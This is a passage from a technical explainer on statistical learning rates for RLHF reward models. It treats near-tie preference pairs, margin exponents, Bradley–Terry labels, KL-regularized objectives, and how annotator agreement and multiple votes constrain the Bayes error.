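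Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, fit the prediction that evenly matched models produce more near-ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that visitors labeled 11.4% of comparisons as ties for the median pair of models. Among pairs whose non-tie votes were split almost evenly, the median was 21.1%. This evidence is only indirect, because a tie label on one comparison does not show that η is near 1/2.

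If rewards take only a few distinct values, the Massart condition can hold for all pairs except exact ties. With five equally likely quality levels spaced one unit apart, 20% of pairs are exact ties, and every other pair has η of at least 0.73 or at most 0.27. Clémençon and colleagues note that a fixed minimum gap between different items is possible only with discrete values.

The rewards of text are always discrete, because there are only finitely many responses of a given maximum length, but this is of little practical use. With 101 levels over the same range, the smallest gap is 0.04, which gives η = 0.51. A dataset of ordinary size could not distinguish these levels from a continuous distribution, and the rewards of real responses may differ by much less than this.

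When a model gives exactly the same answer twice, the pair is an exact tie, which Audibert and Tsybakov's version of the condition leaves out. Near-duplicates, such as the same answer in slightly different words, are near-ties. If 20% of pairs are near-duplicates whose gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rest follow the standard normal example, the share of pairs with η within 0.01 of 1/2 rises from 2.3% to 13%. α is still 1, but C is more than six times as large. A value of α below 1 would require near-duplicates at ever smaller scales, with no typical gap size.

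Developers can also select pairs to avoid small gaps. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse drawing N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with either the worst or a random other response. Suppose annotators then compare the two selected responses and their labels follow Bradley–Terry. The best and the worst have a gap below ε only if all N rewards lie within ε of each other. This has probability proportional to ε^(N−1) for small ε, so α = N − 1. With N = 4 and standard normal rewards, only about 0.1% of best–worst pairs have η within 0.05 of 1/2, compared with 11.3% of random pairs.

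Pairing the best response with one of the others at random helps much less. The other response is sometimes the second-best, which can be arbitrarily close to the best, so α stays at 1. With N = 4, the share of pairs with η within 0.01 of 1/2 falls only from 2.3% to 1.4%.

These calculations assume that the developer can identify the best and worst responses without error. If the developer selects them using an imperfect score, some pairs with tiny true gaps remain and α returns to 1, though with a smaller C. Selection also changes the distribution of pairs on which we measure excess error. A model trained on extreme pairs may do well on similar pairs but poorly on ordinary ones. Pukdee and colleagues show that a large N can leave comparisons between middling responses poorly covered.

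### What a near-tie reveals about the size of a gap

Near-ties are the most informative pairs for estimating the size of the gap between two responses, even though it is hard to learn which response is preferred.

The Fisher information of a label about Δ measures how precisely labels can determine Δ. If each label carries information I, then n labels on the same pair give an estimate of Δ with a standard error of about 1/√(nI). To find I, we square the rate at which η changes with Δ and divide by the variance of a label. Under Bradley–Terry both the rate and the variance equal η(1−η), so

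I = η(1−η)

The slope of η with respect to Δ is η(1 − η), which is largest, at 1/4, when η = 1/2. As Δ rises from 0 to 1, η rises from 0.50 to 0.73, a change that a moderate number of labels can detect. As Δ rises from 4 to 5, η rises only from 0.982 to 0.993, so once annotators nearly always agree, their labels provide little information about how much better the winner is.

By contrast, a label gives less evidence about the gap's direction when the gap is small. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measures how strongly a label favours the true gap Δ over −Δ, on average. This measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for plain Bradley–Terry it equals Δ·tanh(Δ/2), or Δ·(2η − 1).

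| η | Reward gap Δ | Information about size, η(1−η) | Evidence about direction, Δ·(2η−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.250 | 0.0008 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.188 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.090 | 1.76 |

A label on a pair with η = 0.51 gives nearly three times as much information about the size of the gap as a label on a pair with η = 0.9, but only about 1/2,200 as much evidence about its direction. Xing uses this measure of evidence to derive a lower bound on the number of labels any test needs to determine the direction. At η = 0.51, a test needs at least about 2,000 labels to get the direction right 95% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 6,800.

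The two results are compatible because the gap Δ in a near-tie is so small that even a more precise estimate could easily have the wrong sign. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated Δ is 0.2 at η = 0.51 and 0.33 at η = 0.9, but the true gap at η = 0.51 is only 0.04.

In a parametric reward model, the same weights set the reward gaps of all pairs, so labels on one pair help to estimate the gaps of the others, and near-ties can be valuable training data. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) works this out for rewards that are linear in a response's features. The information from a comparison is η(1−η) multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. A good comparison therefore needs a near-even split and a large difference in features. The two necklace answers may well meet both conditions, since people are fairly evenly divided between them and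 one is a long checklist while the other is a short reply. Two near-copies of the same answer also split annotators evenly, but comparing them provides almost no information because their features hardly differ.

Sun and colleagues give similar advice based on their analysis of neural reward models. Their bound on the error in a reward gap contains the factor 1/(η(1−η)), which grows without limit as η approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

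All of this assumes that an even split means a small gap. Xing points out that annotators may also split evenly because they miss a large difference. In Xing's model, attention multiplies the gap by a factor b, and the information per label becomes b²·η(1−η). At b = 0 the labels are coin flips and carry no information about the gap.

### The rates that α = 1 predicts

If a parametric model has the right form, α = 1 gives the n^(−1) rate derived above. Hu and colleagues prove the same rate for their problem when values are linear in known features. In a simulation with 64 to 512 observations, they measured an exponent of −0.96, with a 75% confidence interval of ±0.08.

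For normal rewards, we can also work out the constant. Suppose that each response has d independent standard normal features, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them with a standard deviation of 1. If the direction of the estimated weights is off by a small angle θ (in radians), the model misorders a share θ/π of pairs and its excess error is about 0.14·θ². By the Fisher information, θ² is about (d−1)/(0.36·n) when n is much larger than d. Combining the two gives

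excess error ≈ 0.39·(d−1)/n

With 1,000 features, the excess error is about 0.4 percentage points after 100,000 comparisons and 0.04 points after a million. The constant rises from 0.39 to 0.63 if the rewards are half as spread out, and falls to 0.29 if they are twice as spread out. A fourfold difference in noise relative to the spread of the rewards therefore changes the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about two.

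For a flexible model that assumes only that η has smoothness β in d features, setting α = 1 in Audibert and Tsybakov's rate gives

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The rate gets slower as d grows, but Bradley–Terry helps somewhat because the model only has to learn a reward function of one response. If the learner can estimate that function at the usual rate for its smoothness, d should count the features of one response instead of both. With β = 2, the exponent is 0.67 for two features and 0.50 for four, so the predicted rate is slower than n^(−1/2) beyond four features.

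## What has been proved for ranking and reward learning under low noise?

The classification results above assume that each labelled pair is an independent example, and they bound excess error. Theorems about ranking and reward learning often differ in one of these two respects, which can change the rate. Some assume labels that carry more information than separate comparisons do. Others bound the reward lost by choosing a bad response rather than the loss from misordering a pair.

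### Labels on items instead of pairs

Clémençon and colleagues study problems such as credit screening. A lender has records of n past borrowers, including who repaid, and wants to order new applicants by risk. Let p be the chance that a borrower with given features repays. If only one of two borrowers repays, that borrower counts as the preferred one. The chance that the first is preferred minus the chance that the second is preferred equals p₁ − p₂. This difference takes the place of 2η − 1, so misordering the two borrowers adds |p₁ − p₂| to the excess error.

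Their condition limits how many borrowers can be almost equally risky. There must be an exponent s between 0 and 1 and a constant c such that, for every borrower,

(average over other borrowers of 1/|p₁ − p₂|^s) ≤ c

The average is large if many others have nearly the same p. For a set of rules that has Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V and includes the best rule, the excess error is then at most of order

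(V·log n / n)^(1/(2−s))

At s = 0 the condition always holds and the rate is slow. The condition is still mild for every s below 1, because it holds whenever the values of p have a bounded density. The exponent can therefore be as close to 1 as we like, and Clémençon and colleagues write the rate as n^(−1+ε). The constant grows as 1/ε, and at s = 1 the average is usually infinite.

This rate is faster than the n^(−2/3) that the earlier calculation gave for α = 1, even though α is also 1 here if p has a smooth density, since the share of pairs with |p₁ − p₂| below t is then proportional to t. The rate is faster because the lender picks the rule that makes the fewest errors over all the pairs that the n borrowers form. Most of the sampling noise in this error count comes from an ordinary average over borrowers, in which each borrower's contribution is itself an average over all possible partners.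 The rest of the noise is of order 1/n, which is too small to matter.

Averaging over partners reduces the variance. For a given rule, let D(x) be the share of partners that the rule orders wrongly relative to borrower x. With independent pairs, the variance of a single comparison can be as large as the average of D(x), but averaging over partners reduces the variance to at most the average of D(x)².

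Suppose p is uniform between 0 and 1, and a rule misorders two borrowers exactly when their values of p differ by less than 0.05. It misorders about 10% of pairs and has an excess error of about 0.25 percentage points. The variance is up to 0.10 for independent pairs, but only about 0.01 for labelled items, where we average over partners. In general, the variance is proportional to the square root of the excess error for independent pairs and to the excess error itself for labelled items. As before, setting the excess error equal to the sampling noise gives rates of n^(−2/3) for independent pairs and n^(−1) for labelled items.

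Preference data do not allow this averaging. The lender's 1,000 labels, one per borrower, provide an outcome for all 499,500 pairs of borrowers. If a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between 2,000 responses, only 1,000 pairs have labels. Each response appears in just one pair, so the pairs are independent. Clémençon and colleagues note that, in this case, their argument would require a fixed minimum gap between any two different items to give a rate of n^(−1). Tsybakov's condition with α = 1 still gives n^(−2/3) for independent pairs.

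The developer could instead ask annotators to rate single responses. Clémençon and colleagues also cover ratings that equal a true quality plus Gaussian noise, and the rate is again close to n^(−1) if the true quality has a bounded density. But a reward model has to order responses to the same prompt. If each prompt has four rated responses, each response can be compared with only three others, however many prompts the dataset contains. Averaging over these three comparisons reduces the noise by a limited factor and leaves the exponent at 2/3.

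### Conditions on pairs, on items and on fixed alternatives

Lei and Shi compare several versions of the low-noise condition for labelled items. Their main version applies Tsybakov's condition to random pairs, replacing 2η − 1 with the difference between the probabilities of "first wins" and "second wins". Two items can also have equal labels, so a pair can count as a near-tie under this definition because its labels are usually equal. If the first item wins 5% of the time, the second wins 3% and the labels are equal in the remaining 92%, the difference is only 0.02, but the first item wins 62.5% of the time when there is a winner.

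A stricter version requires the same limit for every item separately, so that no item has too many near-equals. The two versions can lead to different rates even when they hold with the same exponent. In an example from Lei and Shi, an item's quality is uniform between 0 and 1, its label is the quality plus uniform noise, and both versions hold with α = 1. For a finite-complexity set of rules, the condition on pairs gives a rate exponent of 2/3, while the condition on items gives one arbitrarily close to 1. The proof based on the pair condition does not use the averaging over partners, so we should expect its exponent for separately labelled comparisons.

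In label ranking, a learner ranks the same k alternatives for every input, such as ten chatbots for each prompt. *Label Ranking through Nonparametric Regression* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Psaroudaki, 2022) applies Tsybakov's condition to each pair of alternatives. For any two of the ten chatbots, the share of prompts on which they are within t of a tie must shrink as t^α. The paper also assumes that there are no exact ties, that preferences never form a cycle, and that every two alternatives appear together often enough. Its method learns a classifier for each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs, then ranks each alternative by how many others it beats.

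Fotakis and colleagues measure how often the learner gets the whole ranking right. A mistake on a near-tie therefore counts as much as any other mistake, and near-ties increase the number of examples needed much more than they do when the measure is excess error. That number contains the factor k^(4/α), where k is the number of alternatives. For ten alternatives, the factor is 100 at α = 2, 10,000 at α = 1 and 100 million at α = 1/2. The number of examples also grows as a power of one over the target error, with an exponent that depends on α.

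### A condition on the best response

Luo and colleagues apply the low-noise condition to reward models trained on preference pairs. They assume a finite list of possible responses and measure regret, which is the average true reward a developer loses by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the truly best one. Regret depends only on which response is chosen, so a model can misorder two poor responses without any regret.

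Their condition concerns only the best response. For each rival, the share of prompts on which the best response has η ≤ 1/2 + t against that rival is at most a constant times t^α. Since α is the margin exponent here, we call their own parameter ρ. The two are related by α = ρ/(1−ρ), so ρ rises from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to infinity. Luo and colleagues call ρ = 1 the noiseless case, but the labels can still be noisy, because ρ = 1 only requires η to stay a fixed amount above 1/2.

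The condition on each rival implies a limit on how often the best and second-best responses have nearly equal rewards. Since any rival could be the second-best, a general argument has to add up the limits for all rivals, which multiplies the constant by their number. This makes the limit much weaker for a long list of responses, though it has little effect for a list of three or four.

Let m be the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Their main theorem is

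regret ≤ constant × m^(1/(3−2ρ))

Without the condition on near-ties, they prove an exponent of 1/3. The proof of the main theorem picks a threshold t and splits the prompts by the reward gap between the best and the second-best response:

- Prompts with a gap of at most t make up at most a constant times t^α of the total. The proof counts a loss of at most t for each of them.
- On the other prompts, the model can choose wrongly only if its errors add up to more than t. This happens on at most a constant times m/t² of prompts, and the proof counts the full range of possible rewards as the loss on each.

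The total is of order t^(1+α) + m/t². The best choice of t makes the two terms equal, which gives a total of order m^((1+α)/(3+α)), the same as m^(1/(3−2ρ)).

### Testing the exponent

Counting the full range of rewards as the loss is wasteful, because a small error in the estimates cannot cause a large loss. Suppose response a is best but the model chooses b. Then the model's score for b is at least as high as its score for a. The true reward of a can exceed that of b by no more than the error on a plus the error on b, and this sum is at most √2 times the square root of the summed squared errors. Averaging over prompts gives

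regret ≤ √2 × √m

This bound has an exponent of 1/2 and needs no assumption about near-ties, whereas the theorem without the condition has an exponent of 1/3. With the condition, the theorem's exponent is better than 1/2 only if ρ > 1/2, that is, if α > 1. At α = 1, the value that Bradley–Terry typically implies for pairs of responses, the condition gives no improvement over the simple bound.

Combining the condition with the same observation gives a stronger bound. Let u be √2 times the root of the summed squared errors on a prompt. The loss on that prompt is at most u, and it is zero unless the gap between the best and second-best responses is at most u. Prompts with u ≤ t contribute at most a constant times t^(1+α). On prompts with u > t, the loss is at most u, which is less than u²/t, so these prompts contribute at most 2m/t. Choosing t to balance the two bounds gives an exponent of m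 equal to (1+α)/(2+α), which is 1/(2−ρ).

| α | ρ | Exponent of m in the theorem | Exponent from the standard argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exponents in the last column match those Audibert and Tsybakov found for classification with an estimate that is accurate only on average. Lei and Shi prove the same exponents for ranking. Their inequality bounds the excess error by the excess squared loss to the power 1/2 without a condition on near-ties, and to the power (1+α)/(2+α) with such a condition.

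The standard argument also avoids a gap in the published proof. When the best and second-best responses differ by at most t, the loss is at most t only if the model chooses one of those two, and with three or more responses it might choose a much worse one. The argument based on u covers that case because it bounds the loss for whichever response the model chooses.

### From squared error to the number of comparisons

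To turn the theorem into a rate, Luo and colleagues bound m for deep neural networks. If the true reward has smoothness β in d features, m falls as n^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. The regret therefore falls as

n^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2ρ)))

Since β/(d+2β) is less than 1/2 for any β and d, this rate is slower than n^(−1/2) even as ρ approaches 1. The paper calls its rate faster relative to its own rate at ρ = 0, not in the learning-theory sense of "fast". With β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is 1/21 at ρ = 0, 1/14 at ρ = 1/2 and 1/7 as ρ approaches 1. Halving the regret then takes about 2.1 million, 16,384 and 128 times as many comparisons, respectively.

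Networks probably learn faster than these numbers imply. The usual rate for the squared error of a smooth function is n^(−2β/(d+2β)), which has twice the exponent. Lei and Shi reach the corresponding rate for their kernel method. Luo and colleagues get half the exponent because they bound the error by the largest chance deviation over all networks, which shrinks only as n^(−1/2), even though the deviation is smaller for networks close to the right one. If a network reached the usual rate and we used the exponent 1/(2−ρ), halving the regret at ρ = 1/2 would take about 38 times as many comparisons instead of 16,384, which is still more than the four times as many needed at the slow rate.

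The theorem also requires networks far larger than anyone trains in practice. For β = 2, d = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, its formulas give a network about a million units wide and more than 100,000 layers deep.

The theorem also assumes that annotators compare every response on the list with the others often enough, directly or indirectly. In one example from the paper, annotators compare three of four responses many times and the fourth only once. The factor in the error bound then grows in proportion to n and cancels the benefit of more data. In typical reward-model data, almost every response is compared only once, like the fourth response in this example.

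### A simulation with altered labels

Luo and colleagues support the theory with a simulation. Each prompt consists of ten random numbers and has two possible responses, whose reward gap is a sine function of the prompt that ranges from −4 to 4. They generated 16,384 pairs for training and 8,192 for evaluation, then replaced η on 10% to 80% of these pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the altered share increased, a small network trained on the altered data had higher regret on unaltered test prompts, and its regret varied more between runs.

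The altered pairs keep their original gaps, which are often large, and half of the new values of η favour the worse response, so these pairs are not near-ties in the Bradley–Terry sense. On average, a label on an altered pair is equally likely to favour the better or the worse response.

If the altered pairs are a random selection, altering a share q of the pairs has the same effect on the labels as multiplying the distance |η − 1/2| by 1 − q on every pair. At q = 0.8, a pair with η = 0.9 produces labels like those of a pair with η = 0.58. Like the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed, this increases C, here by a factor of five, and leaves α unchanged, so the simulation does not test the effect of the margin exponent. It also uses a single sample size, so it cannot show how fast the regret falls with n. It does show, independently of the theorem, that a network learns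 less from a fixed number of comparisons when many of the labels are random.

### Best and second-best responses in free text

The condition of Luo and colleagues seems reasonable when a prompt has a few distinct options. In a driving simulator, for example, braking may be clearly better than accelerating in most situations. But in free text, the best response has a huge number of near-duplicates that are almost exactly as good. The second-best response is therefore practically tied with the best for nearly every prompt, so the condition fails or holds only with an enormous constant.

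Yet these near-ties do no harm, since a paraphrase of the best response is almost as good as the best response itself. The simple bound of √2 × √m reflects this, because it depends on the reward errors and not on how close the runner-up is. For free text, a gap between the best and second-best responses is neither plausible nor necessary. A better condition would be based on how much worse a response is if a model might confuse it with the best one.

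A developer might also choose from a short list, for example by sampling four responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If the true rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best two of the four have η within 0.05 of 1/2 on about 20% of prompts, compared with 11% for two random responses. The share of near-ties, where η is within t of 1/2, still shrinks in proportion to t, so α = 1 and ρ = 1/2. The standard argument then gives a regret of order m^(2/3), while the published theorem gives only √m, which holds even without a low-noise assumption.

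### Exponential rates for a fixed list of prompts and responses

Much faster rates are possible when the sets of prompts and responses are fixed. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) assumes a finite number of prompts, a finite number of responses to each, and a reward that is a linear function of known features. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that every prompt has a single best response. The reward gap between the best response and each other response is therefore a fixed positive number, though it may be very small.

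Their algorithm takes the share of comparisons that each response won against each rival and converts these shares into estimated reward gaps with the inverse of the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the reward is linear, the gap between any two responses is a weighted sum of gaps that annotators' comparisons measure directly, and usually many weightings would work. For each pair, the algorithm uses the weights that make the estimate least noisy. It then picks the response that comes out ahead of all others. This method requires the comparisons to cover every direction in feature space that matters for the choice. Chen and Tan prove that if they do not, no algorithm is guaranteed to bring the regret to zero.

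The resulting regret is at most exp(−c·n/H), where c is a constant and the hardness H depends on the gaps between the best response and the others. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form. On a problem with hardness H, any algorithm has regret of at least exp(−c′·n/H), where c′ is a larger constant, so no method can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor.

For one prompt with two responses, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the majority of n votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(η − 1/2)²). This is about exp(−nΔ²/8) when the gap Δ is small, so H is proportional to 1/Δ². With 1,000 votes, the bound is about two in a billion at η = 0.6, but at η = 0.51 it is 0.82, which is too weak to be useful.

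Worst-case regret still falls slowly, because the hardest gap again changes with n. A mistake incurs regret Δ, so the regret in the two-response example is at most about Δ·exp(−nΔ²/8). This bound is largest at Δ = 2/√n, where it equals 1.2/√n. Chen and Tan prove that the same algorithm has a worst-case regret of order n^(−1/2), which improves on an earlier bound by a factor of √(log n).

Real prompts are not a short fixed list, and among many prompts some will have very small gaps. Suppose that gaps vary continuously over prompts, with density f near zero, and that every comparison improves the estimates for all prompts, as it does when they share the same weights. Averaging the bound over the gaps gives

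f × ∫ Δ·exp(−nΔ²/8) dΔ = 4f/n

The exponential rate becomes n^(−1), the rate that a correct parametric model reaches at α = 1. Developers can therefore infer little from a theorem for fixed gaps about how learning proceeds when new prompts keep arriving.

### Fast rates from KL regularization

Another group of results reaches fast rates without any limit on near-ties. They use the fact that RLHF does not normally train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring response every time. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the chatbot before RLHF. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over responses. The best chatbot under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

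(probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/λ)

This formula changes smoothly with the rewards, including at a tie. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their true rewards are equal. The best chatbot then gives each response half the time. If the reward model overestimates the gap by g, the chatbot slightly favours one response, and the loss on the regularized objective is about g²/(8λ), so an error ten times smaller causes a loss a hundred times smaller. Without the penalty, the chatbot switches completely from one response to the other as the estimated gap passes through zero, and an error of g can cause a loss of almost g.

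More generally, the loss is approximately the variance of the reward error divided by 2λ. If the squared error of the reward model falls as 1/n, so does the loss. The curvature of the objective makes this fast rate possible, as the low-noise condition does in classification.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove rates of this kind for a simple procedure in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In each round, the current chatbot and the reference model each write a response, and an annotator compares the two. The learner then refits the reward model and replaces the chatbot with the best one for the new rewards. After T rounds, the total regret is of order log T, so the average per round falls almost as fast as 1/T. Without the penalty, the usual worst-case total is of order √T. With an already labelled dataset, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to come within ε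 of the best objective, instead of 1/ε².

Work from 2024 and 2025 had reached these orders under Bradley–Terry with more elaborate methods that deliberately overestimate or underestimate uncertain rewards. Wu and colleagues show that the learner can use its estimates without adjusting them, and they extend the result to preferences that do not follow from rewards. Their theorems assume that the true preferences are among those the learner considers and, for existing datasets, that the comparisons cover the responses the best chatbot would give.

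These assumptions allow near-ties. In the Bradley–Terry version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward gap in any pair is at most 1 and the preference probability is at most about 0.73. The theorem applies even when every pair is close to a tie.

However, the fast rate applies only to the regularized objective. If a reward model's squared error falls as 1/n and nothing limits the number of near-ties, Lei and Shi's inequality guarantees only that its excess error on pairs falls as n^(−1/2). The same model can therefore have a fast guarantee for the chatbot trained with it but a slow one for its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

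The guarantee also weakens as the penalty gets smaller. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best chatbot's probability for any response is within a factor of e^(1/λ) of the reference model's. This is why comparisons that involve the reference model are informative enough. But the same factor multiplies Wu and colleagues' regret bound for general preferences. The factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1, 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 485 million at λ = 0.05. With a very small penalty, the chatbot almost always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, and near-ties between the best responses matter again.

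## Can the margin exponent be estimated from annotators' labels?

The margin exponent α depends on how often a pair's preference probability η is close to 1/2. Nobody observes η directly, and most pairs in reward-model data have only one label. If the two responses appear in random order, annotators prefer the first one half the time however η varies, so we can't learn anything about α from single labels without assuming something about how η depends on the text. Some developers therefore ask several annotators about the same pair and report how often they agree.

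### What an agreement rate reveals

Two independent annotators both choose the first response with probability η² and both choose the second with probability (1−η)². The sum of the two is 1/2 + 2(η − 1/2)². Averaging over pairs gives the agreement rate

A = 1/2 + 2·E[(η − 1/2)²]

where E stands for the average over pairs. The agreement rate therefore measures the average squared distance of η from 1/2. The best attainable accuracy is 1/2 + E|η − 1/2|, which depends on the average distance itself. A determines this accuracy only within limits:

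- The distance is never more than 1/2, so its square is at most half the distance. It follows that the best attainable accuracy is at least A.
- The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the best attainable accuracy is at most 1/2 + √((A − 1/2)/2).

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs (A = 0.73), the best possible accuracy in predicting a label is between 73% and 84%. A reward model that predicts 73% of labels correctly could therefore have between 0 and 11 percentage points of excess error.

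Three distributions of η that all give A = 0.73 show how little the agreement rate says about near-ties.

| Distribution of η | Best attainable accuracy | Share within 0.05 of 1/2 | Largest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.839 or 0.161 | 84% | 0 | ∞ |
| 46% certain pairs, 54% exact ties | 73% | 54%, all exact ties | ∞, leaving out exact ties |
| Beta(0.587, 0.587) | 80% | 7% | 1 |

The beta distribution in the last row is U-shaped. Most pairs have a clear winner, but the density at 1/2 is about 0.71, so the share of pairs within t of 1/2 is about 1.4t.

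An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with different speeds of learning. If the set of prediction rules has finite complexity, the excess error falls as n^(−1) for the distribution in the first row, apart from a logarithmic factor, and is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as n^(−2/3) for the beta distribution. With 54% exact ties, a learner that counts errors may face noise that falls only as n^(−1/2).

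Even a precise agreement rate would not help us estimate α, because very few pairs can determine it. For example, moving 1% of the pairs in the first row's distribution close to 1/2 can reduce α from infinity to zero, yet the agreement rate falls by at most 0.23 percentage points.

### What more votes on each pair add

In the 1960s the psychometrician F. M. Lord studied the same problem with test scores. Each person has an unknown chance of answering a question correctly, and the aim is to find how that chance varies over the population from a short test. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes the problem with coins. If we flip many coins twice each and a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land one of each, then almost every coin must be nearly fair. We learn this about the whole set even though we can learn very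 little about any one coin from two flips.

With k votes per pair, the probability of any result is a polynomial in η of degree at most k. Its average over pairs therefore depends only on the first k moments of η (the averages of η, η², ..., η^k). As Tian and colleagues note, the votes contain no information about higher moments, and different distributions of η can have the same first k moments.

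A third vote on each pair adds no information about the distribution of η beyond what two votes give. If the order of the responses is random, the distribution is symmetric around 1/2, so its third moment follows from its second. The probability that all three annotators agree is 1/4 + 3(η − 1/2)², which averages to (3A − 1)/2. At A = 0.73, this is 59.5% whatever the distribution of η.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of rewards for travel planning, assumes that annotators are equally noisy on every item, and converts an agreement rate of 0.717 over three answer categories into a reliability ceiling of 0.839. With two responses, the same assumption is a Massart condition and gives the highest value of the best attainable accuracy that is consistent with the agreement rate. In support, *TripScore* reports that the model closely predicts how often all three annotators agreed, which was 59.0% of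 the time. This match is weak evidence for equal noise, because pairwise agreement of 71.7% already implies that all three agree on at least 57.5% of items. The rate can exceed that minimum only by half the share of items on which all three annotators differ.

A fourth vote does add information. The share of pairs that split two against two is 11% if every pair has a preference probability of 0.839 or 0.161, 20% for the mixture of certain pairs and exact ties, and 15% for the beta distribution. With enough pairs, a developer could tell these three apart.

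They could not tell the beta distribution from some others, however. In each of the following cases, four votes per pair give exactly the same results as the beta distribution, even with infinitely many pairs:

- Half of the pairs have η = 0.67 or 0.33 and the other half have η = 0.949 or 0.051. The Massart condition holds with h = 0.17.
- 36% of pairs are exact ties and the rest have η = 0.924 or 0.076.

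So these results are consistent with anywhere from zero to 37% of pairs having a preference probability within 0.05 of 1/2. With two or three votes per pair, the upper limit is 55%.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses three human-labelled preference datasets, whose averages range from 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair.

### How quickly the picture sharpens

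For a single pair with η = 1/2, the share of k votes that go to the first response has a standard error of 1/(2√k). That is 0.25 with 4 votes, 0.05 with 100, and 0.01 with 2,500. A histogram of vote shares therefore shows the distribution of η blurred by this much.

Statistical methods can remove some of the blur, a process called deconvolution. Tian and colleagues estimate each moment without bias and then search for a distribution that has those moments. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, instead choose the distribution that makes the observed votes most probable. Both papers measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the estimated values of η would have to move to match the true ones. Given enough pairs, both methods have an error of order 1/k, while the raw histogram's is of order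 1/√k. Vinayak and colleagues also prove that their method's error is of order 1/√(k·log N) when k is large compared with the logarithm of the number of pairs, N.

Labeling more pairs cannot make up for having too few votes on each one. Tian and colleagues prove that with k votes per pair, any method has an expected error above 1/(4k) on some distribution, however many pairs there are. With four votes per pair, that bound is 0.0625.

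Even a much smaller error would not determine α, because an estimate can be close to the overall distribution and still be badly wrong about the near-ties that determine how fast a reward model can learn. For example, moving 10% of all pairs from η = 0.50 to η = 0.55 changes the earth mover's distance by 0.005, yet it could remove every pair within 0.05 of a tie.

Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, finds a similar contrast for measurements with normally distributed noise, which vote shares resemble when k is large. If we assume nothing about the shape of the underlying distribution, the quantiles of an individual effect given its measurement are far harder to estimate than the effect's mean given the same measurement. The best possible error for these quantiles falls only logarithmically in the number of units, N. If the error is proportional to 1/log N,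 increasing N from a thousand to a million halves it.

*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that researchers usually make the problem solvable by restricting the distribution, for example to a beta distribution or to a limited number of distinct values. Either assumption fixes α in advance, regardless of the votes. Every beta density is finite and positive at 1/2, so a beta fit always gives α = 1. A finite set of values always gives α = ∞ if exact ties are excluded.

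No finite dataset can establish α, because it describes the limit as the distance from a tie approaches zero. With k votes per pair, the data provide little information about the distribution at distances much smaller than 1/(2√k). A developer can estimate the share of pairs within a chosen distance t of a tie, or how this share changes between two distances. If the share doubles from t = 0.05 to t = 0.1, the distribution behaves like α = 1 over that range, and if it quadruples, like α = 2. These estimates are also more useful than α itself for a training set of realistic size.

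### Estimating the best attainable accuracy

The best attainable accuracy is easier to estimate than α. Statisticians usually work with one minus this accuracy, the Bayes error. If we knew η for a random sample of pairs, we could estimate it by averaging min(η, 1−η). *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes this estimator and shows that it is unbiased.

The vote share is the obvious substitute for η, but small panels of annotators show larger majorities, on average, than the population they come from. When the population is exactly tied, the average majority among four votes is 69%. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that the Bayes error estimated from vote shares is, on average, either too low or correct. For a pair with k votes, the bias is at most the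 smaller of η(1−η)/(|2η−1|·k) and √(π/(2k)). It shrinks as 1/k under a Massart condition, but only as 1/√k on exact ties. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how common near-ties are, which is what the developer wants to find out.

For the three distributions with A = 0.73, four votes per pair would give the following results.

| Distribution of η | True best attainable accuracy | Estimate from vote shares | Majority of three votes, tested on the fourth |
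|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.839 or 0.161 | 84% | 85% | 79% |
| 46% certain pairs, 54% exact ties | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| Beta(0.587, 0.587) | 80% | 84% | 76% |

The vote-share estimate hardly changes, although the true values differ by up to 11 points. Testing on a fourth vote errs in the other direction, because no prediction based on only three votes can be better than the best prediction based on η. The test therefore gives a valid lower bound.

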